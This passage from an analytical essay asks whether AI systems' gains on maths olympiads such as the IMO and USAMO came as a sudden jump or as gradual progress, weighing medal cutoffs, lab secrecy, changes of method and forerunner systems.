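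Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed models of five sizes through training, with ten random starts for each size. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, though earlier on average in larger models. The researchers then examined attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model draws on. When they copied the patterns from just after a jump into the model from just before it, the model gained most of the ability, so the jump reflected a change inside the model and not just the choice of metric.

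These studies involve much smaller models than the ones that attempted the olympiad, and most compare models of different sizes rather than different training methods. They show that real jumps can occur while averages change smoothly, but not whether the gold-medal scores came from a jump or from gradual improvement.

The USAMO results of March 2025 fit Schaeffer's explanation only partly. The judges gave partial credit, so gradual progress on the harder problems should have earned some points, but the models earned almost none. The scores could still have missed some progress, because olympiad marking schemes give little or nothing for good ideas that don't lead towards a proof.

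### Cutoffs, the calendar and secrecy

Medals make small differences look large, since a single point can separate silver from gold. If a system improved by one point a month, its medal would still change from silver to gold all at once, and newspapers would report a new class of achievement.

The year between contests can also make gradual progress look abrupt. If a system started at 0 just after one IMO and gained 3 points a month, anyone who watched only the IMO would see it jump to 36 at the next. AI Impacts' formula partly corrects for this by subtracting the time between measurements. National contests also help by providing results between IMOs. Without the USAMO, nobody outside the companies would know how weak public models were in March 2025.

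Secrecy does more to hide gradual progress. Google was testing a natural-language system on the 2024 problems but published no score, so what might have been a smooth series is missing its first point. When OpenAI announced its gold-medal score, it planned not to release a model of that ability for several months. Brown wrote that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else.

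But secrecy doesn't explain everything, because Brown also wrote that the result surprised many researchers at OpenAI, though most of them had probably not been following a three-person project. Sheryl Hsu's account is stronger evidence. She told Scientific American about an internal test that ran for a long time because the model was thinking for longer. When the team read the results, the progress made her think that gold might be within reach. This suggests that part of the gain was sudden even for the people who had the data.

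### New methods and their forerunners

The best argument for an abrupt change is that each stage replaced the method of the one before: first a geometry engine, then a search for Lean proofs, then prose proofs from general language models. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) notes, DeepMind's 2024 systems still combined a language model with elements of classic search. A trend line through the scores of Lean provers could not have predicted the gold-medal scores of OpenAI and Google, because their models did not use Lean.

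General models also caught up with Lean systems quickly. Eight months after the silver-medal score, most reasoning models still failed the USAMO almost completely. Four months later, general models matched the best Lean system. Their improvement matters more than the seven points gained over the silver-medal score, because a company can use a better general model for many other tasks.

However, some accounts exaggerate the change. Scientific American wrote that a year before the gold-medal scores, language models struggled with elementary maths. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, solved 96.4% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, according to Berti and colleagues.

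The reply is that weaker systems of the same kind came before every stage.

| System | Forerunner | Time between them | What the forerunner could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, January 2024 | Wu's method, 1978 | decades | half of the 30 geometry problems |
| AlphaProof, July 2024 | Meta's Lean prover, November 2022 | 20 months | ten past IMO problems |
| Gold-medal language models, July 2025 | Deep Think, May 2025 | 2 months | about half the points on the USAMO |
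| Full-marks systems, July 2026 | GPT-5.5, March 2026 | 4 months | 98% on the USAMO |

So all of these results had forerunners, though these are easier to identify in hindsight. In 2022 it was not obvious that Lean provers would reach a medal-level score before general language models, or that they would then lose their lead within a year.

AlphaProof is the best candidate for a real jump, because it was so far ahead of the Lean provers of 2022. The extended IMO series also has its largest break in July 2024. The gold-medal scores of 2025 attracted more attention, but an earlier system had already come much closer to that level.

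Progress could also have shifted to a faster trend, rather than jumping once or continuing at the old rate. AI Impacts found both a jump and a faster trend in superconductors. A new material in 1987 raised the record temperature by as much as the earlier trend would have in 140 years, and the yearly gain afterwards rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. In AI, METR originally estimated that the time horizon for software tasks doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, puts the new rate at tenfold a year. Its author expects growth to slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, because companies can't keep increasing that share.

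Progress at the olympiad since late 2024 looks more like a faster trend than a single jump in July 2025. Reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Scores on short-answer contests rose first, and scores on proof problems followed within a year.

The three IMO scores can't confirm this. They fit a straight line, but they would also fit a jump in 2025 to a system that could score 42 on most papers and by chance got one with a problem 6 it couldn't solve. The number of entrants also grew, which tends to raise the best score even if the typical system is no better. Future IMOs can't extend the series, because 42 is the maximum.

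A better test is possible for models that anyone can download. Researchers could give DeepSeek's models from January 2025 onwards the same new olympiad exam, with the same amount of computing and graders who don't know which model wrote which proof. The exam would be equally difficult for all of them, and the older models couldn't have trained on an exam written after their release. The test would leave out AlphaProof and the two gold-medal models of 2025 unless their owners took part.
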